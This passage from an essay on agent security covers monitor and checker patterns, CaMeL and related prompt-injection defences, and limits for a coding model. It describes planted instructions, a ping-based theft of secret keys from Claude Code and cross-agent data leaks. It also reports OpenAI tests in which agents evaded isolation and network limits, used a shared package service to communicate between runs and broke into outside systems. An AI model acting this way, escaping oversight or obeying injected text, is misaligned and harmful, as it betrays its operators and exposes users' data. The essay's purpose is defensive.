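| Slow down by 2 m/s | 19 m | 18 m/s | 32.4 m | 51.4 m | Allow |

Suppose the complex program holds the trolley's speed. A second later the barrier is 45 metres away. If the program tries to hold that speed again, the check blocks it, because holding speed and then braking would take 60 metres. The simple program brakes fully instead, and the trolley stops after 40 metres, 5 metres short of the barrier.

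The check doesn't have to work out why the complex program commands the trolley to hold its speed, or whether that is a good idea. As long as the trolley starts in a position from which it can stop, every permitted command leaves it in another such position, so it never hits the barrier however bad the complex program is. But this is true only if the brakes work as well as the check assumes. If the track is wet and they slow the trolley by only 4 metres per second every second, stopping takes 50 metres. The trolley then hits the barrier at about 6 metres per second, even though the check worked as designed.

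Sha's real example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight-control software is complex, while its secondary software uses control rules from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. Under the normal software, the aircraft should stay within the range where the secondary software can keep it stable.

In a related pattern called doer/checker, a complex program does the work and a simple one accepts or rejects the result. Sha describes a fast, unverified sorting program that can rearrange the items in a list but can't change, add or delete any. A simple program then checks in one pass whether the list is in order. If the list is wrong or late, a slower, verified program sorts it instead. The final list is always correct, regardless of how the fast program works.

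Both patterns need a safe fallback after a rejection. The trolley can stop, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so it needs a second program that can fly it. The payments company has a tolerable fallback before it releases a patch, because it can keep its current software, whose fault it knows about. After release the fallback is worse, because restoring the old software doesn't return money customers have already paid.

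### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

Unlike the trolley, agents built on language models can mistakenly follow instructions in text they were only meant to read. Attackers exploit this by planting instructions in web pages, emails or files, a technique called prompt injection. For example, a customer's complaint to the payments company might end with a request to send all card records to an outside address.

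CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, limits what such text can do. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's design. Suppose an engineer asks the system to read the latest complaint, look up that customer's charges and email a summary to the payments team.

1. A planning model sees the engineer's request but not the complaint. It writes a short program that lists the steps.
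2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When a step involves understanding the complaint, such as finding the customer's number, the interpreter calls a second model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each use of a tool, it checks these labels against the company's policies.

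The planted request can't add a second email, because the planning model never reads it. It might still cause the second model to return another customer's number, and the labels help prevent this. A policy could block lookups of any number taken from the text of a complaint and allow only the number from the customer's login.

### What CaMeL costs

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance tasks in which an orchestrator delegates to four specialised agents. Giving every agent its own CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, compared with undefended agents. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points.

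Most failures came from committing to a plan too early. If a search result shows that another step is needed, an ordinary agent can add it, but CaMeL can follow only the paths already in its program. Sometimes an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones. The program continued anyway, because the planning model had written it before seeing the reply.

These runs included no policies on data, which can reduce task completion much more. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved its success on banking tasks. Results on the full benchmark, AgentDojo, vary widely. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that CaMeL completed 67 percent of tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the model, found that it completed 49 of 97 harmless tasks. In the tests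 for *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 and SecureClaw completed 59. None of the 629 attacks on CaMeL in those tests succeeded.

The models and set-ups differed, so there is no single figure for how much CaMeL reduces task performance. But the newer measurements don't support the claim in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) that its performance is "comparable".

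The smaller losses of the strongest models suggest that a capable planner helps, since the planner has to anticipate every situation before it sees any data. A weak planner will write more programs that fail to do the job, but it won't make it easier for the complaint to add steps to the plan, because the interpreter prevents that. So a more capable planner may be necessary for good results but not for this kind of security.

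### Gaps between agents and inside the interpreter

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent directs another, even if each agent uses CaMeL correctly. They asked an orchestrator to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the information to an outsider. The database agent and the orchestrator both followed their plans, but the orchestrator pasted the summary into its message to a third agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request and sent the email as well.

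The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides each message into an instruction and a set of values. The instruction can't contain anything from a tool, and the receiving agent's planning model can't read the values. In tests of 949 attacks on each of five models, 12.9 percent succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 percent when each agent had its own CaMeL, and none with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL lowered the success rate on the maintenance tasks by another 3.2 points on average. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so these attacks were probably too weak to show how much the newest models need such protection.

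The interpreter can have faults too. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL can leak secrets because it reruns failed programs. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, such as whether a balance is above a certain amount, and enough reruns can reveal the rest. They built an alternative whose interpreter comes with computer-checked proofs about where data can flow, which brings it much closer to Anderson's requirement that people be able to verify the monitor. On the banking tasks, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks and completed the tasks about as often as CaMeL does without its policy checks.

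CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues built on top of CaMeL, checks the whole program before any step runs, so it can enforce rules about the order of steps, such as requiring approval before release. In a simulated response to a security incident, it caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues chose most of the rules because CaMeL can't easily express them, so the result doesn't measure how often CaMeL would miss unsafe plans in practice.

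Fixed plans are hardest to use for work on a computer screen, where each click depends on what is visible. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote branches in advance for many situations, such as a cookie banner covering the page. Its programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with four in AgentDojo, and kept up to 57 percent of the performance of frontier models. An attacker couldn't add a branch, but could make the system take the wrong one by disguising an advertisement as a cookie banner.

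### Six designs for agents that read untrusted text

CaMeL is one example of a broader approach. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs, all based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

| Design | How it limits the agent | What an attacker may still be able to do |
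|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Trigger a listed action through the user's own request |
| Plan, then execute | The model chooses its actions before reading outside data | Change the contents of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate, restricted model reads each document and returns, say, "yes" or "no" | Get the attacker's own document misclassified |
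| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads untrusted text without tools | Corrupt the values that the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute (CaMeL) | The model writes a program that handles the untrusted data | Corrupt the values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence an earlier step, such as a database search |

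An action selector would suit a customer-service assistant that only sends links to order pages, but a coding model needs far more freedom. For coding agents, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider it safest to show them outside documentation only in a strict format. A second model would turn the documentation into a list of functions, with each name limited to, for example, 30 characters. This would probably remove any attack, but it would also remove useful explanations. The payments company's coding model would receive the function for sending the bank an identifier, but probably not the sentence saying that the bank deletes identifiers after 24 hours.

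### Limits for the coding model

The payments company can combine four simpler limits:

| Limit | What it prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The model works on a copy of the code | Damage to the live software while the model works | A bad patch |
| It has no live credentials | Charging cards or opening customer accounts | A patch that does so after release |
| It must return its patch in a fixed format | Changes to the tests or other parts of the software | A fault in the files it may change |
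| A separate program handles release | Release without tests and approval | A fault that the tests and the approver miss |

To enforce the fixed format, a small program could accept changes only to the payment code and reject any that add an outside package. It could also reject any explanation that doesn't cite a record for every claim, although a model can still mislead by choosing which records to cite.

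Only the release program would hold the live credentials. It would run the tests itself and record a digital fingerprint of the patch that the engineer approved. If the patch changed afterwards, its fingerprint would no longer match and the program wouldn't release it. A coding model couldn't get an untested patch released by persuading the controller to skip the tests, because the controller couldn't release the patch either.

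Limits may also keep a controller to its own job, as Liu's managers seemed to plan better when they couldn't open the code.

### Harm through permitted actions

Limits don't help if they still allow the harmful action. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, which asked for permission before running many commands that could send data to unknown sites, but not before running "ping", which checks whether another computer is reachable. Instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and include them in the address it pinged. Looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker. In at least six of the eleven real attacks the paper analyses, the agent had more permissions than it needed.

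Developers can't always tell in advance what an agent will need, since its task may change as it learns more. They also have to turn instructions such as "do not share sensitive data" into exact rules, and they don't yet have a reliable way to check that the rules match the instructions. A controller that sets up its own workers can add to the problem, as some managers did in the CLAWARENA-TEAM tests.

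A very capable component may also find gaps in its restrictions that its developers overlooked. During internal tests at OpenAI, agents with some safeguards switched off used a shared software-package download service to communicate between supposedly isolated runs and to get around restrictions on internet access. They also broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, without an outside attacker directing them.

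*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that this doesn't discredit limits, because the package service violated established security principles. It could make requests on the agents' behalf that they weren't allowed to make directly. This is a fair defence of the principles, but real systems often depend on large services that nobody can check completely. A more capable component is more likely to find the remaining flaws, so the capability gap still matters unless the enforcing software is as small and well tested as Anderson required.

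### When the danger is in the output

Limits on the coding model don't restrict its patch once the company releases the patch. A patch that behaves well only in the test environment could get past all four of the company's limits. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which an attacker can't make a coding agent download a malicious package but can have it add a reference to the package. When the program fails to run, the engineer may install the package to fix it.

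Advice can be dangerous in the same way. Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL checks what goes into tools but not what people read. If a document contains a hidden instruction to forward it to an outside address, the agent may repeat that instruction in its summary, and an employee may follow it.

The payments company can reduce this risk by limiting the released software too. A small program between the payment software and the bank could hold any charge that matches another from the same customer, for the same amount, within the past two days. The patch couldn't bypass this program, and the program would catch most double charges, whatever their cause, without analyzing the patch. If someone bought two identical train tickets, the program would hold the second charge until an engineer approved it. But it wouldn't detect missing charges, such as subscription payments that the bank ignores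 as repeats, unless the company had thought to add a rule for them.
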